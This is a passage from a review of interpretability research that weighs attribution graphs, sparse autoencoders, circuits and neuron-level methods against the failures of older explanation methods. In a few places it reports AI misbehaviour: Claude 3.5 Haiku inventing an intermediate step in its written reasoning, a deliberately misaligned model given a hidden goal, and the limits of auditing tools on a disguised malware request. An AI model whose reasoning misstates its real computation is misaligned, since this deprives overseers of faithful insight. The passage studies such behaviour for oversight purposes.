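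For example, suppose a "Dallas" direction has an activation of 2.0 and a link of weight 0.6 to a "Texas" direction, so it contributes 1.2. If a "state" direction adds 0.5 and an error node adds 0.3, the total input to "Texas" is 2.0, and the 15 percent from the error node is unexplained.

The corrections in the second step hide how much the transcoder misses. Without them, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out the easiest tokens, but the replacement is still far from a full explanation of the model.

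*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated "Texas" directions before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with "California" directions, it answered "Sacramento". Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated directions for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". In another case, it worked backwards from a target answer to invent an intermediate result in its written reasoning. Someone reading only that reasoning could easily have missed this.

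These are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When the method works, an experienced user can sometimes spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting further checks. This is much faster than earlier circuit work.

The graphs often fail when the important step is selecting where to attend, because they treat the attention patterns as fixed. For example, Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a direction for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In this respect the graphs are worse than patching, an older method, which can at least locate the heads involved in the selection.

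Unusual prompts are also a problem. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with jumbled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace why. Safety auditors are especially interested in prompts like this. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would very likely miss important computation in an audit.

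### Extensions and automation

In May 2025 Anthropic released free software for making attribution graphs, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). By August, users of the website Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs. That month, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations reviewed the first replications. Other teams had reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on models with 4 billion weights or fewer, but error nodes often kept them from tracing the important steps. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it might show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. By 2026 Neuronpedia also offered a tool from the OpenMOSS project that includes attention in the graphs.

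Circuit analysis may not need sparse dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and circuits made of neurons were as small and accurate as those made of SAE directions. Earlier comparisons had used each MLP layer's output, where the neurons' activations are mixed together. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits, and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

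Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders clearly better than neurons, but they used different measures, including how easy each unit is to interpret. Subject-verb agreement in sentences built from templates is also an easy test. However, Arora and colleagues got results similar to Anthropic's on prompts about cities, states and capitals. If their finding holds for harder behaviours, circuit analysis could succeed even if researchers stop using dictionaries, so the forecasts for the two methods should be less closely linked.

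Computers can now do much of the search for important components, but interpreting those components is harder to automate. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and they found no automatic way of grouping directions that met all their needs. Claims that AI agents can do the whole job need careful testing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including the numbers of individual heads, and wrongly credits the study to Anthropic. An agent that appears to discover this circuit may only be recalling its training data, so a fair test needs an unpublished circuit.

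### Training models to have small circuits

Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's dictionary, and others at OpenAI tried making the model itself simpler (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

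For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of components that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

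Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which makes this a better result than a plausible diagram.

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day to interpret. Training and running their sparse models is a larger burden, since these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger models were more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They conclude that the method can't produce an interpretable frontier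 model or fully explain an existing one.

They suggest two ways around this. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the patterns found there in frontier models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, and to cover only an important behaviour such as deception. In a first test on a four-layer model, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. They ultimately aim for complete understanding, but acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Thrun had suspected of much smaller networks.

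### Backup heads, many layers and long tasks

Patching can miss a component if another can perform the same function. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads began copying it instead. Researchers call this self-repair. Eight of the circuit's 26 heads are backups. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to work without some of its parts because its training randomly switched parts off, but they didn't test this.

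Chinchilla may also have backup components. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the two components that pushed most strongly towards the right letter and let the rest of the model respond, the effect was much smaller than the components' direct effect. Later components may have compensated, although the researchers couldn't rule out other causes. Finding backups requires disabling several components together, and Chinchilla's 5,120 heads form about 13 million pairs.

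Effects that pass through many layers are also hard to predict. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the corrected replacement model and to the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew with each layer, and larger dictionaries increased them. Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs easier to read by merging steps that a model repeats over several layers, but the original model may depend on that repetition. A computation can also be spread across attention heads. Gao and colleagues note that this spreading usually prevented other researchers from finding simple circuits when they extended attribution graphs to attention in 2025.

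Long tasks multiply the work because each graph explains a single token. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning while running commands and reading the results. At an hour and a half per graph, tracing every token would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Most tokens won't matter, but researchers would need a way to find those that do. The cause of a bad command might be a sentence the model wrote much earlier, and explaining that sentence would take more graphs. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that long chains of reasoning would require better methods and perhaps help from AI. Its published case studies used short prompts, so they don't show how well the method works on long reasoning or tool use.

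### Where circuit analysis stands

The probability of the *full-explanation claim* now looks lower than the 17 percent it started at. The claim requires circuits for more than half of a set of realistic tasks chosen by outsiders. Anthropic's researchers chose their own short prompts and succeeded on about a quarter of them, and even in those cases they explained only part of the computation. Weight-sparse models allow much fuller explanations, but only of simple tasks in small models.

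The *added-value claim* is still mostly untested. Dictionaries have lost to simpler methods in several comparisons, but none of these circuit studies tested its approach against a rival team with equal time and other tools. Lindsey and colleagues believe they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they didn't record their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison. There is little reason yet to move far from 33 percent.

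The 2025 case studies would have met the *residual-use claim* if Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, counts as a frontier model of its day. Researchers used the graphs to propose mechanisms, then supported them with experiments on the model itself. Free software and shorter analysis times make continued use likely. But the claim will be met in 2028 only if someone publishes such a study of a frontier model, and most outside researchers have been using the tools on much smaller ones.

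## Do the new methods pass the tests that exposed the old ones?

Some saliency maps lost credibility because they barely changed when researchers randomised the network, and some probes lost it because they scored well on arbitrary labels. Since 2025 researchers have run similar checks on sparse dictionaries and circuits, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The new methods fail several of these checks. Some failures come from how researchers score dictionaries, and better controls have already helped. A harder problem is that two equally good searches of the same model often return different dictionaries or circuits.

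### Dictionaries of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2018 saliency check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations of the original and randomised models, then had a language model label 100 directions from each SAE. To score a label, they marked some words in a text and asked a language model whether these were the ones that would activate the direction.

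For the largest model, labels from the random networks scored about as well as labels from the trained one. Scores were close to chance in a control where each word got a new random input vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, so this check gets harder to pass as models grow.

One reply, which Heap and colleagues offer themselves, is that a random network still passes on structure from its input. If "bridge" always enters the network as the same vector, a random layer turns it into another consistent vector, and an SAE can find a direction for it. The label "the word bridge" would then be accurate, although the network has learned nothing. Their small simulations suggest that random layers may even strengthen such structure. Similarly, the outline of a bird in a saliency map came from the photograph. In both cases, a convincing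 explanation is poor evidence that training produced the structure it describes.

SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but the label scores don't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each direction. In the trained model, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

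*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper produces a similar result with a fully randomised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several activation patterns correlated significantly with whether a sentence was favourable, and a simple probe could also partly predict this.

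This demonstration used correlations and a probe, so it doesn't directly test dictionaries or circuits. But researchers can apply its remedy to all of these methods by running the same analysis on randomised copies of the model and counting only results that clearly exceed what the copies produce. For probing, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

### Dictionaries with random directions

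Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model intact and randomised part of the SAE. They worked mainly with a version of Gemma 2 that has 2 billion weights, and trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions. They compared these with three handicapped versions:

1. **Frozen decoder.** Every direction keeps its random starting value, and training only adjusts when it becomes active.
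2. **Soft-frozen decoder.** Directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
3. **Frozen encoder.** The pattern that activates each direction is random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the direction itself.

The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs on all four standard tests.

| Test | Trained | Soft-frozen |
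|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels in predicting which texts activate a direction | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe that uses the single best direction for a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing test replaces some of the model's activity for "Paris" with its activity for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

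The soft-frozen dictionary is less random than its name suggests, because training can move a direction a long way towards something useful without breaking the similarity limit. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two unrelated directions in these 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

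The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test. It reconstructed only 58 percent of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, clearly worse than a trained SAE. But at one setting it scored 0.70 on probing, the same as the trained SAE. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with a concept by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the concept.

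Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check an SAE's directions against those features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, which is a concern for auditors because dangerous behaviour may be rare. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, and don't conclude that SAEs can't work.

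### Can experiments on the model settle it?

The result of a causal test depends on what the researcher changes and what they compare it with. Defenders of the new methods often argue that these tests separate real features from false ones, because a direction must matter if changing it changes the output as its label predicts. Causal editing exposed the frozen decoders when probing did not, which partly supports this argument.

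In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a group of neurons that passed the usual causal test for a misleading reason. A small version of Qwen3 answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also carried over to rephrased and new questions. A researcher could easily have concluded that these neurons hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

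Yavuz then gave the same neurons the activations they have for other capital questions, and the answers stayed the same. The neurons' activations were nearly constant. The model needs this constant signal, but there was no sign that it carries information about Paris or any other city. Probes had the opposite problem, since they could find information that the model did not use.

The fix is to replace activations with those from comparable inputs instead of with zeros. Wang and colleagues already did this in their 2022 search for the indirect-object circuit, so much of the better circuit work avoids this mistake. More complicated causal methods can still go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and others that existing methods for matching parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm can, in general, find a match even in a random network.

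### Two runs, two dictionaries

An SAE starts from random values, so researchers can train it twice from different starting values and check whether it finds the same directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of the directions were shared between runs. They concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

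Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, to measure how often directions reappeared across runs. They counted a direction as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of directions were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30 percent for Llama, because the models and dictionary sizes were different.

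The unstable directions mattered less to the model's predictions, and removing them did little damage even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Their labels were more often about spelling, with "substring" appearing in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the labels for stable directions. Unstable directions from different runs lay in much the same region of activation space, so the runs found something in the same place but divided it into concepts differently.

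This work also provides a better version of the random-network test. When Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2, the share of stable directions collapsed, but label scores could still be high. Measuring stability across runs can therefore detect a failure that label scores miss. It requires training at least one extra dictionary, which takes substantial compute for a frontier model.

Stability trades off against accuracy. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable directions but reconstructed activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling the directions from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly retraining. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations nearly as well.

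Even two identical dictionaries can describe the same activation differently. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for law, (0, 1) for medicine, and (0.71, 0.71) for malpractice. The activation (2, 1) could be 2 units of law and 1 of medicine, or 1 unit of law and 1.41 of malpractice. Both descriptions are accurate and use two directions, but an auditor looking for malpractice would see it in only one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that a stable dictionary doesn't rule out such differences. It also proved that descriptions become nearly unique if the directions that are active together are distinct enough, and introduced an SAE that was both more stable and more accurate than the standard one.

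### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They found that many circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Standard search methods would not reveal this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods average over all the examples of a task and return a single circuit, without checking whether the model handles every example the same way.

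Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended the result to GPT-2 and the indirect-object task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and each chose the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off. They shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Removing either circuit reduced the rest of the model to guessing, so neither was just a by-product of the search.

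Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the model has no single privileged mechanism for the task looks too strong given some of their own results. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had 11 connections in common, where chance would give none. With only those 11, the model chose the right name more than 90 percent of the time, and three of them were enough for 86.7 percent accuracy. The model could still do the task without any one of the three, but removing any two cut its accuracy to about 31 percent. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately, but not for both together.

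The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how strict the test is. Choosing the more likely of two names is an easy test. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 percent when the circuits only had to do the task, and by 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Different circuits may also be partial views of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models continuing a repeated sequence, as in predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the words were. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections from one kind also helped with the other. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most conditions gave at least 99 percent of a circuit's performance. As a check,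 the researchers trained small models to use different components for two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

Makou and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers usually score circuits. When scoring, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Many published circuits may therefore be less complete than they appear, though the stricter scoring is easy to adopt.

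Different small groups of neurons can also produce the same change in a model's answer. Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a large Qwen3 model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz ran similar experiments on three smaller models with 12 neurons per question, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Giving the neurons their activations from a simpler question, whose answer was "Simba", usually changed the answer, and random neurons never did this. A few of the 12 were often enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. So changing an answer by removing 18 neurons doesn't show that those 18 are the mechanism.

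### New texts and new wording

The 2021 BERT study found neurons whose apparent meaning changed from one collection of texts to another. Sparse dictionaries may reduce this problem, but a direction's label is based on texts that activate it, and those don't show which similar texts fail to activate it.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write ten new texts resembling those that activated a direction, then checked how many of them the direction responded to. In a dictionary of about a million directions for Gemma 2, 1,347 of the directions tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. People who didn't know which texts were which rated 79 percent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83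 percent of texts that had activated the direction, so poor imitation doesn't explain the misses.

Only 6 percent of well-labelled directions failed this badly, but Tian and colleagues had excluded rare directions and those that didn't respond to shortened examples. These exclusions removed 79 percent of the directions in dictionaries of this size. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 to a million directions.

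Rare directions seem to be the most fragile. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which directions stayed active in SAEs trained on GPT-2. Raising k, the number of directions these SAEs keep, from 32 to 128 cut the share of rare directions that survived a paraphrase from 64.5 to 49.7 percent. The size of the dictionary made little difference, which seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' result, but their dictionaries were far larger and used a different activation rule.

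Rare directions often score just above the cutoff. Suppose k is 2 and the top three scores are 0.9, 0.51 and 0.50. If new wording lowers the second score by 0.02, that direction disappears from the description, although the model's activations have hardly changed. A higher k also makes reconstruction more accurate, so an SAE that scores better on reconstruction can be less reliable for finding rare concepts. Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by training SAEs to keep the scores of active directions above those of their closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the survival rate of rare directions by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little loss of accuracy.

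### Faulty yardsticks

Researchers' judgment of whether such repairs work depends on the tests they use to compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of these tests, by running each test five times on the same SAE and changing only the random seed. Some scores varied by about 0.2 percent, but one had an average of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021, so researchers can learn very little from a single run of that test.

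Two of the tests had a more serious problem than noise. One checks whether deleting the directions for a concept damages only the probe for that concept. The other checks whether deleting directions removes a bias that researchers planted in a probe. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE trained, which would mean that training made the SAE worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

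The tests also often miss the small differences that researchers usually care about. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the variants from chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Different tests ranked the variants almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.08. Saliency researchers also found that their tests conflicted. Many claims that a new type of SAE is better than the last may therefore be wrong.

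The most reliable test in the audit uses the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, in which SAEs brought no overall gain over ordinary probes. Chanin attributes the test's reliability to its larger number of tasks and more careful probe fitting. The evidence that SAEs make poor classifiers therefore comes from more reliable measurements than much of the evidence that they are improving.

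### How much the old pattern repeats

Trusting high label scores repeats the mistake people made with saliency maps. Researchers now have good alternatives, such as checking whether results are stable across runs and comparing them with results from random networks, but they don't yet use them routinely. The misleading causal tests and inflated circuit scores are also straightforward to fix, but nobody has yet found a general way to get the same dictionary or circuit every time.

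These results lower the probability of the *full-explanation claim* a little further. Some directions with excellent labels stay inactive on half of the texts their labels describe, so even a good description may not predict when a direction is active. When several circuits can reproduce a model's answers, doing so is weak evidence for any one of them, and predicting the effects of interventions matters more.

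The *added-value claim* is less affected. An auditor who follows an unstable direction to a real flaw has still found the flaw, if another method confirms it. It is riskier to assume a request is safe because no direction in the dictionary flags it, since a rare direction may fail to activate when someone rewords a dangerous request. The *residual-use claim* hardly changes, since saliency maps and SHAP stayed in use after failing comparable tests.

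## Is the situation different this time?

Using the base rate means treating dictionaries and circuit analysis as ordinary successors to saliency maps and probes. Supporters and critics both say the new methods are different in important ways. A difference matters to the forecast only if it removes an obstacle that held the old methods back or adds one they didn't face.

### Experiments on the model

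Researchers can change a network's activations and check whether an explanation predicts the effect. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because researchers have complete access to them and can run as many experiments as their computing power allows.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested explanations of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion weights. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text, then put back activations that a language model had guessed from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the guessed activations repaired 73 percent of the damage that a simulation could repair. The descriptions also made it possible to write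 texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. A description that only sounded right would be unlikely to pass either test.

An experiment can also supply the label for a dictionary direction. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gave an image model a blank white picture, strengthened one direction, and had a connected language model describe the result. Because the picture was blank, the description could not reflect outlines in the input, as some saliency maps did.

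However, researchers could test the old methods too. They retrained image classifiers without the highlighted pixels and deleted properties that probes had found, but these tests mostly exposed failures without leading to fixes. Experiments on activations can also mislead. For example, neurons that seemed to store capital cities turned out to supply a constant signal. Better access helps researchers discard bad explanations sooner, which slightly raises the chance of added value, mainly for circuit analysis, because each step in a circuit is a prediction they can check.

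### Specialist users

A customer who gets a misleading explanation of a loan refusal usually can't check it, but an auditor can, and may need only one good lead. If one lead in five is right and each takes an hour to check, the auditor finds a real flaw about every five hours, which may be worth the time.

There is some evidence that specialists get results this way. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to confirm what their activation translator had suggested. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Neurons also helped them show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Neither tool is a sparse dictionary,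 so these cases show what experts can do with information from inside a model but don't show what dictionaries add.

Expertise has not reliably protected against failures in the past. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues studied often relied on intuition when explanations conflicted. Many specialists also helped build the tools they judge, and few outsiders are available to check their work. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. Having specialist users makes the tools more likely to stay in use, but only slightly more likely to outperform simpler ones.

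### AI agents as researchers

The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights and about 1.3 million neurons. If it cost a hypothetical 10 cents to describe each neuron, AI agents could describe them all for about $130,000.

Recent measurements suggest agents can describe neurons fairly well. In tests by Tigges and colleagues, a judge model used the agents' descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures measure different things in different models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better agents.

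Random text is also an easy comparison. One neuron in the 2026 study responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. A description that left out tornadoes could still score very well, because few random passages mention either. Agents are much worse at describing how a unit affects the output. In Anthropic's small test, Claude Opus 4.7 did barely better than chance when it had only the texts that activated each direction.

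Agents can also run whole investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with the activation translator did better than baselines on a benchmark where the agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents could succeed even without the model's training data, which the successful human teams in Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise had access to.

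Most of the old methods failed for reasons other than a shortage of labour. Computers produced rules, saliency maps and SHAP scores with hardly any human effort, and the results were still incomplete or unfaithful. Circuit analysis is an exception, because each circuit used to take weeks or months of expert work. Automation therefore helps circuit analysis more than it helps dictionaries, whose labels language models already write. It also reduces the work needed to run baselines, since an agent can read transcripts or search training data just as easily. Even describing every neuron would leave the connections between them unexplained.

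### Are larger networks harder to read?

A larger network has more neurons to explain, but each one might be easier to understand because the network has less need to use one neuron for several concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested this and found that neither larger scale nor other design choices alone made individual units more interpretable. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

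Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread that evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had seemed interpretable. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

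He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader concepts. One neuron might cover many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks mixed unrelated concepts whenever they ran out of neurons, the small versions should have been the hardest to read. The field's most famous confusing neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, turned out to detect a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

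Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

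These percentages depend on judgements about how many weak activations to include and what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against taking any single score too seriously, and describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests are a reason to want outside replication of figures that depend so much on judgement.

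#### Support from other studies

Part of that support comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), work from Anthropic's Fellows programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the token "John" in response to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture.

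Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The 1 percent figure comes from a more lenient test than the ones neurons failed in 2023. Those earlier tests required the texts that activate a neuron to have something in common.

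*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for such results. Superposition creates interference between concepts, and there would be too much interference if superposition were everywhere. Linsefors expects it in the running total that passes between layers, where saving space matters more, but not in the neurons. If so, dictionaries might still be useful for the running total even if they aren't needed for the neurons.

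Dictionaries may also have been finding individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes transcoder directions that each match a single neuron in what activates them and what they output. It also finds that the most active neurons explain most of the model's computation and are about as easy to interpret as transcoder directions.

#### More neurons per token

The strongest counterevidence concerns how many neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the increase in error within the same 2.9 percent.

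| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number grew 36-fold. Explaining how the largest model predicts one token would therefore require accounting for about twenty times as many neurons.

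Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. The 92.2 percent figure excludes one group that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that group included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8 percent. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting of tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model.

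*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) helps to reconcile the conflicting results. It studied "Rosetta neurons", which behave similarly in separately trained networks, in language models of up to 30 billion weights and image models of up to 5 billion. As models grew, these neurons became more selective and more numerous, but they made up a smaller share of the total, and the rest remained less selective. If the number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons to the power 0.7 (an invented exponent), a network with 100 times as many neurons would have about 25 times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share would fall to a quarter of what it was. Someone who picked out the clearest neurons would then find larger networks easier to read, but someone who had to explain every neuron might find them harder.

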